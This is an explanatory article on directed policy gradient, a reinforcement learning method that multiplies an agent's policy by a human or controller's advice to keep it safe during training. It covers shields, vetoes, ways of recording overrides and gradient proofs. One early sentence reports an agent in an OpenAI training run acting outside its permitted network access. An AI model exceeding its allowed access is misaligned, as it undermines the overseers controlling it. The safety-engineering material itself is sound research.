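# Safe reinforcement learning from human advice: directed policy gradient and its guarantees

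## Reinforcement learning, safety during training and human advice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. The agent shifts its behaviour towards actions that earn high rewards, without being given the right answers in advance. Directed policy gradient is a reinforcement learning method that lets a person, or a controller that engineers already trust, change the agent's action before the agent takes it. The learning rule remains valid despite these changes. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method for agents that share their surroundings with co-workers, users or clients.

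Misbehaviour during training is also a problem for the largest AI systems. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent acted outside its permitted network access, although the reward signal already penalised that behaviour, according to the IANS news-agency report *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Researchers tested directed policy gradient and related methods on far smaller systems. The neural network in the 2018 paper has one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and its task is to find a way across a grid of 29 by 27 cells.

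### A robot on a table

*The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same group, describes a simple simulated task that illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. A robot on a square table one unit wide has to dock at a charging station in the middle. At each step it receives its *state*, which is two coordinates and a heading. It then takes one of three *actions*: drive forward 0.005 units, turn left by 0.1 radians (a little under six degrees), or turn right by the same angle. The simulator returns a *reward*, a single number, which is +100 for docking and −50 for falling off the table. An attempt, or *episode*, ends when the robot docks, when it falls, or after 2,000 steps.

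The robot can dock from its starting corner with seven left turns and about a hundred forward steps. The nearest edge is only twenty forward steps away once the robot faces it.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step t to the end of the episode T, with later rewards counting for less:

R_t = Σ γ^τ r_τ, summed over the steps τ from t to T

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 100 counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value, so a robot that wanders before docking gets a lower return than one that drives straight there. A *policy*, written π, assigns a probability to every action in every state. When the robot is close to an edge and facing it, a sensible policy might assign a probability of 1 per cent to driving forward and split the rest between the two turns. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return.

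A newly started robot has no such policy. It knows nothing about edges, and can learn that driving off the table is bad only from the −50 reward that follows. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most learning algorithms begin without outside knowledge and gather experience through partly random exploration. One standard method is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with some small probability. The random choices ignore risk. They waste time in irrelevant parts of the state space and can damage the agent or harm things and people around it. A simulated robot can be reset after a fall, but a physical one may be destroyed.

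### What one fall changes

Policy gradient methods keep the policy in a set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and change those numbers directly according to the returns. In the simplest arrangement there is one parameter w(s, a) for each action in each state, which expresses a preference for that action. The softmax function turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp w(s, a) / Σ_b exp w(s, b)

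The probabilities sum to one and none of them is ever exactly zero. After an episode the agent goes back over its steps and applies the following update to each:

w ← w + α R_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here α is a small step size, and the gradient ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the log-probability of the chosen action fastest. A large positive return produces a large step in that direction, and a negative return produces a step in the opposite direction. The survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) gives essentially this rule and traces it to Williams's 1992 REINFORCE algorithm. The 2018 paper on directed policy gradient writes the rule as a loss to minimise, −Σ R_t log π(a_t | s_t), which is equivalent.

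As an invented example, suppose the robot is one step from the edge and facing it, with all three preferences at zero, so each action has a probability of one third. It drives forward and falls. With α = 0.01, and ignoring discounting, the update lowers the preference for driving forward by 0.33 and raises the preference for each turn by 0.17. The probability of driving off the edge drops from 33 to 23 per cent. A second fall from the same state reduces it to about 15 per cent, a third to 8 and a fourth to 4. A bigger step size would prevent some of those falls, but it would also make the agent overreact to chance outcomes. A neural network's parameters serve many states at once, so the update can also reduce the risk at similar spots along the edge. With or without a neural network, a robot that learns only from its own rewards has to fall at least once before it can learn to avoid falling.

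### On-policy and off-policy learning

A person can take the controls when the robot nears the edge, but this causes problems for policy gradient because of how it updates the policy.

For a single decision, the expected return is Σ π(a) R(a), where R(a) is the return that follows action a. Its gradient is Σ R(a) ∇π(a), which equals Σ π(a) R(a) ∇ log π(a) because ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a). This is the average of R(a) ∇ log π(a) over actions drawn from π, so an agent that draws its actions from π and applies this update to each one moves towards higher expected return on average. If the actions occur with other frequencies, the average update is different and is not guaranteed to point towards higher expected return.

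Human advice can make the estimated policy gradient point in the wrong direction if the learning rule treats every action as the policy's own. Suppose a robot in the middle of a table has only two choices that matter, driving forward, with a return of 10, and turning, with a return of 6. The policy gives each a probability of one half. When the robot samples from its own policy, the average update correctly changes the preference for driving forward by +1, before multiplication by the step size. If a supervisor overrides the robot so often that it turns four times out of five, and the learning rule doesn't account for this, the average change becomes −1.4. The robot then learns to avoid the better action because the average includes so many turns, each with a positive return.

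Learning is *on-policy* when the algorithm evaluates or improves the same policy that produces the behaviour. Plisnier and colleagues call policy gradient "strongly on-policy" because it converges only if the executed actions come from the exact distribution that the policy produces, which rules out both separate exploration and advice. They report in a footnote that Proximal Policy Optimization, a more robust and advanced policy gradient method, also diverged in their tests when even a few outside directives overrode its behaviour, but they give no figures. Being on-policy also means that plain policy gradient needs a lot of data, because each update requires fresh experience from the changed policy.

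*Off-policy* learning tolerates a gap between the policy under study and the one in control. Q-learning, the classic example, estimates a value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. After a step from s to s′ with reward r it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum covers all possible next actions, regardless of which one the agent takes, so the formula does not depend on who chose the action. In SARSA, a closely related algorithm, the value of the next action actually taken replaces the maximum, which makes the algorithm on-policy. Some versions of policy gradient also allow the acting policy to differ from the learned one, and Plisnier and colleagues cite several in their 2019 paper. The strict condition applies to the plain policy gradient method that they set out to extend.

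### Safe afterwards or safe throughout

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as the search for high-return policies in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". An agent can be safe in one of these phases but not the other. A robot may fall three hundred times in training and be badly damaged, even though its final policy is safe. Another may get through training undamaged because a guard turned it away from every edge, then drive off the table once someone removes the guard.

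Competitions tend to reward the finished policy. In their survey, García and Fernández discuss the helicopter-control task of a 2009 reinforcement-learning competition, which judged performance after the learning phase. The winning entry evolved a population of neural networks, some of which copied controllers that already flew without error, and it allowed only slight changes to them. Because a crash carried a very large negative reward, a high score implied few crashes. García and Fernández point out that avoiding crashes during learning also matters in itself when the learning takes place on a real machine.

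Their survey divides the methods into two groups by what they alter. One group changes the objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return, which can be high even when some outcomes are disastrous. In an example from Heger (1994) that the survey reproduces, one policy has an expected return of 311 and another has 310 (after subtracting a small term common to both), so the usual criterion favours the first. In the worst case, however, the first yields 44 and the second still yields 310, so a worst-case criterion favours the second. Risk-sensitive criteria are less drastic. They trade the return against a measure of risk, such as the variance of the return or the probability of entering an error state. Constrained criteria maximise the return subject to a limit, for instance that a robot may fall in at most one episode in a hundred.

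A better objective does not by itself keep the agent out of danger during training. Heger's worst-case variant of Q-learning, for example, replaces each estimate with the lower of the old value and the value implied by the latest outcome, so the estimate for driving off the edge drops only after the robot has done so. The method also hurts performance. Gaskett tested it in 2003 on a simulated cliff with random disturbances and found it extremely pessimistic.

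The other approach keeps the same objective but changes how the agent explores. Some methods guide exploration with a computed risk measure, while others use outside knowledge. García and Fernández identify gaps in each kind of outside knowledge. Initial knowledge, such as a starting policy copied from a teacher, gives no protection once exploration leads to states the teacher never covered. A policy derived from recorded demonstrations depends on their quality and also gives no protection in states they don't cover. A teacher who stays available during learning can deal with new situations as they arise, and directed policy gradient uses such a teacher.

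The routes overlap, as García and Fernández acknowledge in their survey, because changing the objective also changes exploration. They classify a method as a change of exploration if it leaves the objective unchanged, and Plisnier and colleagues place their own work in this category. For the table task, they use a backup policy, a simple controller that takes over whenever the robot is too close to an edge and facing it, and makes the robot turn until it no longer faces the edge. The rewards of +100 and −50 stay the same.

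### What people can contribute, and when

Human help comes in several forms, and for safety the most important difference is timing. Najar and Chetouani distinguish demonstration, where the teacher performs the task, from advice, which is everything a teacher can communicate without performing it. Advice includes guidance about future actions and feedback on past ones. Guidance may narrow the choice to a few actions or name a single one. Feedback may be evaluative, judging how good the action was, or corrective, in which case it also tells the agent what the right action would have been.

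Plisnier and colleagues use "advice" more narrowly, for input that arrives before the agent acts, and contrast it with feedback. Their definition is more useful when accidents are a concern. Overrides also need a separate category, because the agent cannot choose its action when it is overridden.

| Human input | When it arrives | Content | For the robot on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Usually before learning starts | The task, performed by the teacher | A person steers it to the charger a few times |
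| Advice | Before the action | A recommendation among the actions | "Better turn left here" |
| Override | At the moment of action | A replacement for the agent's choice | A controller turns it away from the edge |
| Evaluation | After the action | A score or a verdict | A penalty for driving towards the edge |
| Correction | After the action | The action that would have been right | "You should have turned left" |

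The same input can also enter the learning process at different points. Reward shaping adds the person's score, R_h, to the task reward, R, so the agent learns from R + R_h. Value shaping uses the input to change the agent's estimates of how good its actions are, while policy shaping uses it to change the action probabilities directly. Najar and Chetouani also list decision biasing, in which a suggestion affects the current choice of action without changing the stored policy.

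Most methods for learning from people rely on feedback. In the 2018 paper, Plisnier and colleagues object that a reward or punishment given after the agent acts "cannot immediately prevent it from wrong-doing". A robot, for example, may already have fallen by the time the teacher presses the button. The 2019 paper extends the objection to an earlier form of policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013. Their method does act on the action probabilities, but it learns the person's preferred policy gradually from feedback, so the bad action remains available until enough feedback has come in.

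The complaint is hard to dispute when applied to the first bad act, but it is weaker when applied to the first serious accident, because a watchful teacher can punish the robot for heading towards the edge well before it goes over. Feedback can also carry over to situations the agent has not yet met. In TAMER (Knox and Stone, 2009), the agent fits a model to a person's past scores and uses it to predict the score for other states and actions. Neither early punishment nor prediction guarantees safety, because the robot may still sample the forbidden action before the penalties have had their effect. A teacher who can intervene before the robot acts can prevent this, provided they notice the danger in time.

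This requires a lot of work from the teacher. García and Fernández note that constant monitoring is burdensome and that there is no rule for when a teacher should give advice. Some methods instead have the learner ask for help when its confidence is low, which only works if its confidence is low in dangerous situations. Waiting for advice also slows training. In a system by Thomaz and Breazeal, the agent began every cycle with a 1.5-second pause so that a person could send a message. At that rate, a full 2,000-step episode on the table would include fifty minutes of waiting.

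A supervisor who intervenes to prevent accidents creates an additional difficulty for a policy gradient agent. Only advice and overrides arrive early enough to stop a robot from falling off a table, but they also mean that the robot's actions are no longer samples from its own policy. Directed policy gradient addresses this by multiplying the agent's action probabilities by the adviser's weights before the agent draws an action, so the adviser's influence becomes part of the policy that the learning rule updates.

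## How directed policy gradient combines advice with a learned policy

Directed policy gradient works with two sets of numbers in each state. The *learned policy*, π_L, is the agent's own policy, and the *advice*, π_H, is a weight for each action. The *adviser* who supplies these weights may be a person, a program standing in for one, a backup controller or another policy. The agent multiplies the two sets action by action and rescales the products so that they sum to one:

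π(a | s) = π_L(a | s) π_H(a | s) / Σ_b π_L(b | s) π_H(b | s)

The result, π, is the *advised policy*, and the agent draws its action from it.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the robot on the table is close to an edge. Its learned policy gives driving forward a probability of 0.5, turning left 0.3 and turning right 0.2. The adviser wants to rule out driving forward and has no preference between the turns. One decision then goes as follows:

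1. The agent observes its state.
2. It computes the learned policy, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).
3. The adviser supplies the weights (0, 1, 1).
4. The agent multiplies the two and gets (0, 0.3, 0.2).
5. These products sum to 0.5, so it divides each by 0.5 and gets the advised policy, (0, 0.6, 0.4).
6. It samples an action from the advised policy, say a left turn, and carries it out.
7. It stores the advice together with the state, the action and the reward.
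8. After the episode it computes the returns and updates its parameters, using the advised probability of the left turn, 0.6, where plain policy gradient would use the learned probability, 0.3.

The last two steps distinguish the method from simply overriding the agent. The loss is the standard policy gradient loss, with the advised policy inside the logarithm: −Σ R_t log π(a_t | s_t, π_H(s_t)). The agent must keep the advice to recompute the 0.6 at the end of the episode. In their 2019 paper, Plisnier and colleagues describe computing the gradient from the combined policy as the key insight. The agent also samples its actions from that policy, so learning stays on-policy.

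### How strongly the advice acts

The same learned policy, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), responds to different kinds of advice like this (rounded to two decimals):

| Advice | Weights | Forward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | (1, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mask | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Soft advice | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Directive | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

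A *mask* gives some actions zero weight and the rest equal weight. *Soft advice* favours some actions but leaves every action possible. A *directive* allows exactly one action.

Advice multiplies the odds between two actions by the ratio of their advice weights. In the example, the learned policy's odds of turning left against driving forward are 0.6 to 1. The soft advice weights these actions 8 to 1, so the advised odds are 4.8 to 1. Actions with equal weights keep their original odds, so the mask leaves the two turns at 3 to 2.

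Only the ratios between the weights matter, so they don't have to sum to one. The 2018 paper represents missing advice as a uniform distribution and the 2019 paper as a list of ones, with the same result.

Soft advice has a fixed strength, whereas a learned policy can become more and more confident. Suppose the robot has learned to drive forward with probability 0.98 and make each turn with probability 0.01. The same soft advice then lowers the probability of driving forward only to about 0.92. This is useful if the adviser is mistaken, but it won't keep the robot on the table. A mask works however confident the agent is. Plisnier and colleagues accordingly describe soft advice as optional and reserve directives for safety rules that the agent must obey.

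The rule is undefined if the adviser gives every action zero weight, because it then requires division by zero. *Shields*, components that block or down-weight actions according to a safety specification, can have the same problem. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines a shield as a mask that gives each action a 0 or a 1, with the same rescaling, and adds a default policy for states in which the shield allows no actions. The 2018 rule has no default policy, so the adviser's designer has to make sure that at least one action always remains.

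### Where the advice enters the network

The neural network in the 2018 paper has two inputs, the state s and the advice π_H, and computes its output in three lines:

h = tanh(W₁ s + b₁)

ŷ = σ(W₂ h + b₂) ∘ π_H

y = ŷ / Σ_a ŷ_a

The first line passes the state through the hidden layer, and the second turns the result into one number per action. The sigmoid function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ∘ means element-by-element multiplication. The last line rescales the products into probabilities.

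The sigmoid outputs need not sum to one, because a single division after the mask is enough to normalize them. In the robot's state they might be 0.75, 0.45 and 0.30, which are in the same proportion as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mask removes the first, and dividing the other two by their sum gives 0.6 and 0.4, as before.

Training changes only the weights W₁ and W₂ and the biases b₁ and b₂. The advice multiplies the output these parameters produce and doesn't pass through them. Plisnier and her co-authors took the idea from an earlier network that Steckelmacher and colleagues designed for agents whose available actions vary. They argue in the 2019 paper that advice doesn't make training harder, because it has no parameters of its own and doesn't enlarge the state the network has to learn about.

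Because the advice multiplies the network's output, a zero blocks an action from the first training step, whatever the parameters are. If the advice were instead fed in alongside the coordinates as three more inputs, a new network would have to learn by trial and error what those inputs mean. A zero would block nothing at the start of training, and the network might learn to ignore the advice.

The drawback is that the agent cannot treat advice as information. Its learned policy in a given state is the same whether or not someone is advising it. If a supervisor tells the robot to turn left only when a person is standing on its right, the network cannot learn this connection from the advice.

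### Safety probabilities and vetoes

Later work derives the same formula from probability theory. In a probabilistic logic shield, the weight of an action is the probability that the action is safe, so it has a definite meaning that the weights in a person's soft advice usually lack. A program calculates this probability from logical rules and uncertain facts about the state, and a neural network may supply the probabilities of those facts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes the result as conditioning the policy on safety. If driving forward is safe with probability 0.1 and both turns are certainly safe, the example policy becomes about (0.09, 0.55, 0.36). By Bayes' rule, these are the probabilities that the robot chose each action, given that its choice was safe.

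People often supervise by vetoing rather than by stating weights. Suppose the agent proposes an action drawn from its learned policy, and a supervisor approves action a with a fixed probability k(a). After a veto the agent draws again, in the same state, until a proposal passes. The chance that the agent proposes a in a given round and gets approval is π_L(a) k(a). The chance that a round ends in some approval is the sum of these products over all actions, Z. Adding up the rounds gives

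π_L(a) k(a) [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = π_L(a) k(a) / Z

which is the product rule with k as the advice. Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling. Approval probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 thus produce exactly the same behaviour as the soft advice in the table.

Vetoes take more work, however. With those approval probabilities Z is 0.31, so the robot makes 3.2 proposals on average before it can act. If the policy gives driving forward a probability of 98 per cent and the supervisor always vetoes it, the robot makes 50 proposals on average. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) calls this way of conditioning a policy "very inefficient". The equivalence also depends on fixed approval probabilities, so a supervisor who gives in after the third identical proposal produces a different distribution.

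*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) draws a related distinction between post-shields, which transform the policy's choice, and pre-shields, which give the policy the possible choices as an input. The preemptive shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) is a pre-shield that removes the unsafe actions at every step and gives the agent a list of the rest. This list contains the same information as a mask. A series of vetoes can lead to the same action but gives the agent less information.

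Suppose the robot proposes driving forward, gets a veto, proposes a left turn and gets approval. The advised probability of the left turn was 0.6 if the supervisor would also have allowed a right turn, and 1 if not. The agent has the same record in both cases but should make different updates. In the second case the left turn was the only possible outcome, so the agent has nothing to learn from it at this step. To calculate Z, the agent needs the weight of the right turn, which it never proposed.

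The agent could work around this by sampling. The gradient of log π(a) is the gradient of log π_L(a) minus the gradient of log Z, and the gradient of log Z equals the average gradient of log π_L over approved actions. The agent could therefore keep proposing actions until a second one is approved, and use the gradient of log π_L for that action to estimate the gradient of log Z, without executing the action. The estimate is right on average, but it adds noise and doubles the supervisor's work. Directed policy gradient doesn't need this estimate because it requires a weight for every action in advance.

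### From policy reuse to policy shaping

Agents took guidance from other policies long before 2018, but their learning rules had to be able to learn from actions another policy chose. In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2006), Fernández and Veloso considered a robot that has learned to reach one place in an office and now has to learn the way to another. At each step the robot follows the old policy with probability ψ, and otherwise follows the new policy with some random exploration. In their experiments ψ started every episode at 1 and shrank by 5 per cent a step, falling below one half at the fifteenth step, so the robot began on the old route and relied increasingly on what it was learning. The method needs an off-policy learner, and they used Q-learning.

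Policy reuse adds the two policies in proportion to ψ, whereas directed policy gradient multiplies them. Suppose the old policy is to always turn left in the robot's current state, and ψ is one half. Policy reuse then changes the example policy to (0.25, 0.65, 0.10), so the robot still drives forward a quarter of the time. With addition, an adviser can rule out an action only by taking full control, but with multiplication it is enough to give that action zero probability in the advice. However, addition can make the agent try an action that its learned policy has almost abandoned, which soft advice may not do under multiplication.

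The multiplication itself comes from work on human feedback. In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced an algorithm called Advise, in which a person labels the agent's actions "right" or "wrong" after the agent has taken them. Earlier methods usually converted such labels into rewards, and someone had to decide how many points a "right" was worth. Advise treats them as evidence about which action is best. It assumes that the teacher knows the best action but that a label matches the teacher's judgement only with probability C, the consistency. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action, the probability that the action is optimal is

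C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. A "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by C/(1 − C), and a "wrong" label divides them by the same factor, so only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters. With C = 0.8, one more "right" than "wrong" gives a probability of 0.8, and two more give 0.94. With C = 0.55, two more give only 0.60. At C = 0.5, the labels are noise and the probability stays at 0.5.

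This version allows several actions to be optimal in the same state. Griffith and colleagues mostly assume that the teacher has a single best action in mind, so an action's weight also depends on the labels given to the other actions. The weight of action a is then C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^D, where D is the sum of the differences for all the other actions. Suppose driving forward has two more "wrong" labels than "right" ones, turning left has one more "right" than "wrong", and turning right has equal numbers of each. With C = 0.8, the rescaled weights are about 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20. Multiplying them by the example policy and rescaling again gives about 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14.

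Griffith and colleagues justify the multiplication with a result from statistics showing that it is the optimal way to combine probabilities from conditionally independent sources. Their agent uses Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a distribution over the value of each action, so its policy also gives the probability that each action is the best. They acknowledge that these estimates are only approximate and that the algorithm becomes confident too quickly, so they tuned an exploration setting by hand to compensate.

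That justification does not carry over to directed policy gradient. A policy gradient agent's probabilities result from many small updates towards higher returns, so a probability of 0.5 for driving forward does not represent a 50% belief that driving forward is best. The adviser's weights need not be beliefs either, since a backup controller can forbid an action without estimating anything. The case for multiplying in directed policy gradient is practical: a weight of zero blocks an action, equal weights leave the policy unchanged, and the agent can differentiate the result.

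In 2018, Plisnier and colleagues changed the earlier scheme in two ways. The adviser supplies the weights directly instead of labeling past actions, and the multiplication happens inside the policy that the agent trains, which allows the technique to be used with policy gradient. In their experiments, a program imitating a human teacher gave the advice, all of it as directives.

### Other advisers and other learners

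The Actor-Advisor (2019) uses the 2018 rule but allows more kinds of adviser. For the robot on the table, both the backup policy and a simple heuristic issue directives. The heuristic makes the robot turn when it is near the charger but facing the wrong way. When neither applies, the agent receives a list of ones and follows its learned policy alone.

The adviser can also be an old policy, learned on one grid of rooms and used to advise a new agent on a grid whose doors have moved. Some of its advice is out of date, so Plisnier and colleagues add 1 to each of its probabilities before multiplying them by the new agent's. The weights then lie between 1 and 2, so even an old policy that is certain of its choice can at most double the odds in favour of an action. Plisnier and colleagues see an advantage over policy reuse in not having to choose a value for ψ. But the added 1 also sets the strength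 of the advice. Adding 0.1 instead would let the old policy multiply the odds by up to 11.

The Actor-Advisor is named after its adviser, a *critic*, which is a second learner that estimates the value of each action. In ordinary actor-critic methods, the policy, or actor, learns from the critic's estimates instead of its own returns, so the critic has to evaluate the actor's current behaviour. In the Actor-Advisor, the critic only gives advice, and the actor still learns from its returns. The critic can therefore be an off-policy learner. The Actor-Advisor uses Double DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, which reuses experience from a buffer of 20,000 steps.

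A softmax function with a temperature of 0.1 turns the critic's estimates into weights. The 2019 paper classes this as soft advice because every weight is above zero. On the usual definition of temperature, though, if two actions' estimated returns differ by 1, one action gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other. A difference of 1 is small in these tasks, where success earns 100. The advice is therefore nearly a directive, and the actor's own probabilities would have to favor another action extremely strongly to outweigh it.

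Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) applied the product rule to an off-policy learner in *Transfer Learning Across Simulated Robots With Different Sensors*. A simulated robot with eight proximity sensors first learned to drive around a room, and its policy then advised a robot that had only a camera. Advice can affect an off-policy learner's choice of actions, its policy update, or both, whereas in directed policy gradient it always affects both. For the update, the researchers moved the learned policy slightly towards its product with the advice, in addition to the usual step towards the actions that the critics rated highest.

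Plisnier brought this work together in her doctoral thesis, *Guiding the Exploration Strategy of a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. According to the abstract that Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2023) published for the defence, the thesis extends the Actor-Advisor to discrete and continuous actions and to on-policy and off-policy learners. The abstract uses the term "learning correction" for what lets policy gradient benefit from outside guidance. The thesis also introduces Self-Transfer, in which the adviser is a policy trained briefly on the same task the agent is about to learn.

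Continuous actions need a different procedure, because the agent can't multiply and add up infinitely many probabilities. In *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning in an Air Compressor Management Problem*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2023) worked with three compressors whose motors can run at any speed between 400 and 600 revolutions per minute, or stop. The agent draws a large number of candidate actions from its learned policy, then picks one at random with probability proportional to the adviser's probability density for that action. Actions that the learned policy favours appear more often among the candidates, so the final choice approximates the product of the two policies. With several advisers, the agent consults one at random at each step.

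They call the rule *policy intersection* because an action can be chosen only if both policies give it a non-zero probability. If the adviser accepts none of the candidate actions, their algorithm falls back on the learned policy. That is reasonable when the adviser is an old controller from a similar machine, but a safety adviser would lose control exactly when the agent proposed nothing safe. Plisnier and colleagues note that a designer can let either policy decide when the two have no action in common, and for safety the adviser's policy would have to decide.

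## Proofs about learning under advice

Proofs about learning under advice address only whether the agent's updates still raise the expected return on average when somebody else influences its actions. They do not establish that the agent is safe. A robot with a flawless learning rule can fall off a table hundreds of times if nobody stops it, while a reliable backup controller would keep it on the table even if the learning rule were useless.

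### Crediting forced actions to the learned policy

The simplest way to add a supervisor to a policy gradient agent is to replace the agent's action with the supervisor's and leave the learning rule unchanged. The agent then applies the update R_t ∇ log π_L(a_t | s_t) to an action it did not choose. If returns are positive, it learns to prefer whichever action the supervisor forces most often, like the robot that learned to turn when it should have driven forward, and negative returns do more damage.

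In ordinary policy gradient, as a bad action's probability falls, the agent samples the action less often and so pushes its probability down less often. If a supervisor keeps forcing the action, these updates continue however small the probability gets. The loss for a forced action with a return of −1 is log π_L(a), which has no lower bound, so the agent can keep reducing the loss forever by making π_L(a) smaller.

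Suppose an agent starts with equal preferences for two actions, one returning −1 and the other 0, and has a step size of 0.1. Without a supervisor, the agent lowers the probability of the bad action from 50 to about 6 per cent in 100 average updates. If a supervisor forces the bad action at all 100 steps, its probability falls to about six in a billion.

The forced action may well be the right one, but early in training, returns are often negative whatever the agent does. In the grid of rooms that Plisnier and colleagues used in 2018, the agent loses 0.1 points per cell, and an episode ends after 500 steps if the agent hasn't found the goal. A teacher who forces the correct door in such an episode makes the agent less likely to choose that door on its own. A neural network also spreads the error to other states.

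### Three ways to record an override

The agent can avoid this error by changing which action it records. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compare the options when a verified safety check replaces or blocks the agent's unsafe actions. If the agent learns from the executed action, the reward matches what happened, but the action did not come from the current policy, which is normal in off-policy learning but a problem in on-policy learning. If the agent learns from the action it proposed, the update fits the current policy, so they recommend recording the proposed action for on-policy methods. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) gives the same rule for safety filters, which are controllers that check each action and correct it when necessary.

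Learning from proposals works because the override becomes part of the environment. If a backup controller turns every "drive forward" at the edge into a left turn, then "drive forward" is a command that makes the robot turn left there. If f(b) is the action the robot carries out after proposal b, the expected return is Σ π_L(b) R(f(b)), and its gradient is the average of R(f(b)) ∇ log π_L(b) over proposals. This average is correct because the agent draws its proposals from π_L.

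Directed policy gradient offers a third record, the executed action under the advised policy. The three differ most clearly under a directive. Suppose the robot is at the edge, its learned policy gives each of the three actions a probability of one third, the backup controller forces a left turn, and the return is −10. The preference for turning left then changes as follows, before multiplication by the step size:

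| Action credited | Probabilities used | Change at a single visit | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | Learned policy | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| Proposed | Learned policy | −6.7 if the agent proposed a left turn, +3.3 if not | 0 |
| Executed | Advised policy | 0 | 0 |

The correct average is zero, because the learned policy cannot change what happens in that state. Crediting proposals produces this average only because random errors cancel over many visits, and those errors would be ten times as large if the return for docking were 100.

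Several proposals may lead to the same executed action. The average of their updates equals the update for the executed action, computed from its combined probability under the agent and adviser. Directed policy gradient calculates this average exactly, while the proposal method samples it, so directed policy gradient's updates are never noisier. But recording proposals doesn't require the adviser's weights, so the proposal method also works when the adviser is a person who takes over the joystick.

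Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied the same choice for continuous actions, where a safeguard moves each unsafe action to the nearest safe one. They proved that the best achievable return is the same whether the safeguard is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. For stochastic policies that learn with a particular estimate of each action's advantage, the two treatments also produce identical updates. This is because there is no known general formula for the probability of a corrected action, so both treatments use the probability of the proposed one. When the agent has a short list of actions and known weights, it can compute the probability of the corrected action, and directed policy gradient uses that probability.

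Crediting proposals has another weakness, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action and earn the same return, so the agent can't tell a nearly safe proposal from a very unsafe one. According to *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), learners that estimate action values then overrate unsafe proposals that the filter corrected. On the table, "drive forward" at the edge would be credited with the good return of the turn that replaced it. This overrating does no harm while the backup controller is running. The usual remedy is a penalty for each correction, which improved training in the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues but also changes the objective.

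### The gradient under advice

The gradient for directed policy gradient follows from taking the logarithm of the product rule. With Z as the sum of π_L(b) π_H(b) over all actions b,

log π(a) = log π_L(a) + log π_H(a) − log Z

The advice does not depend on the agent's parameters, so the middle term has no gradient. The gradient of log Z is the average of ∇ log π_L(b) over actions drawn from the advised policy. This gives

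∇ log π(a) = ∇ log π_L(a) − Σ_b π(b) ∇ log π_L(b)

The update therefore compares the executed action with the average action under the advised policy.

A softmax policy chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp w(a), where w(a) is the action's preference. Multiplying by π_H(a) gives exp(w(a) + log π_H(a)), so advice adds log π_H(a) to each action's score. An advice weight π_H(a) of 1 adds nothing, a weight of 0.1 subtracts about 2.3, and a weight of 0 pushes the score to minus infinity. If a is the executed action, the gradient of log π(a) is 1 − π(a) with respect to w(a) and −π(b) with respect to the preference w(b) of any other action b. These formulas are the same as without advice, except that π is now the advised policy.

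For the robot with learned probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a left turn produces these gradients:

| Advice | Forward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1, 1, 1) | −0.50 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Mask (0, 1, 1) | 0 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Soft advice (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | −0.16 | +0.23 | −0.06 |
| Directive (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the formula reduces to the ordinary gradient, because the learned probabilities always sum to one and the average it subtracts is therefore zero. With a directive, only one action is possible, so the average equals that action's own term, the two cancel, and the gradient is zero. A mask gives the ordinary gradient for a policy that has only the allowed actions, and does not change the preference for the blocked action.

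Plisnier and colleagues proved the cases of equal weights and directives in their 2019 paper. They conclude from the directives case that a backup policy can cover large parts of the environment without disturbing what the agent learns elsewhere.

The gradient is zero for a step where a directive forces the agent's choice, so the agent learns nothing about that choice, but the directive still affects the returns of earlier steps. Suppose an agent in the grid freely chooses the correct door out of the first room, and a teacher then directs it through the remaining doors to the goal. The return for the free choice includes most of the 100 points at the goal, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. Without help, the agent might have wandered until the episode ended and become less likely to choose that door again.

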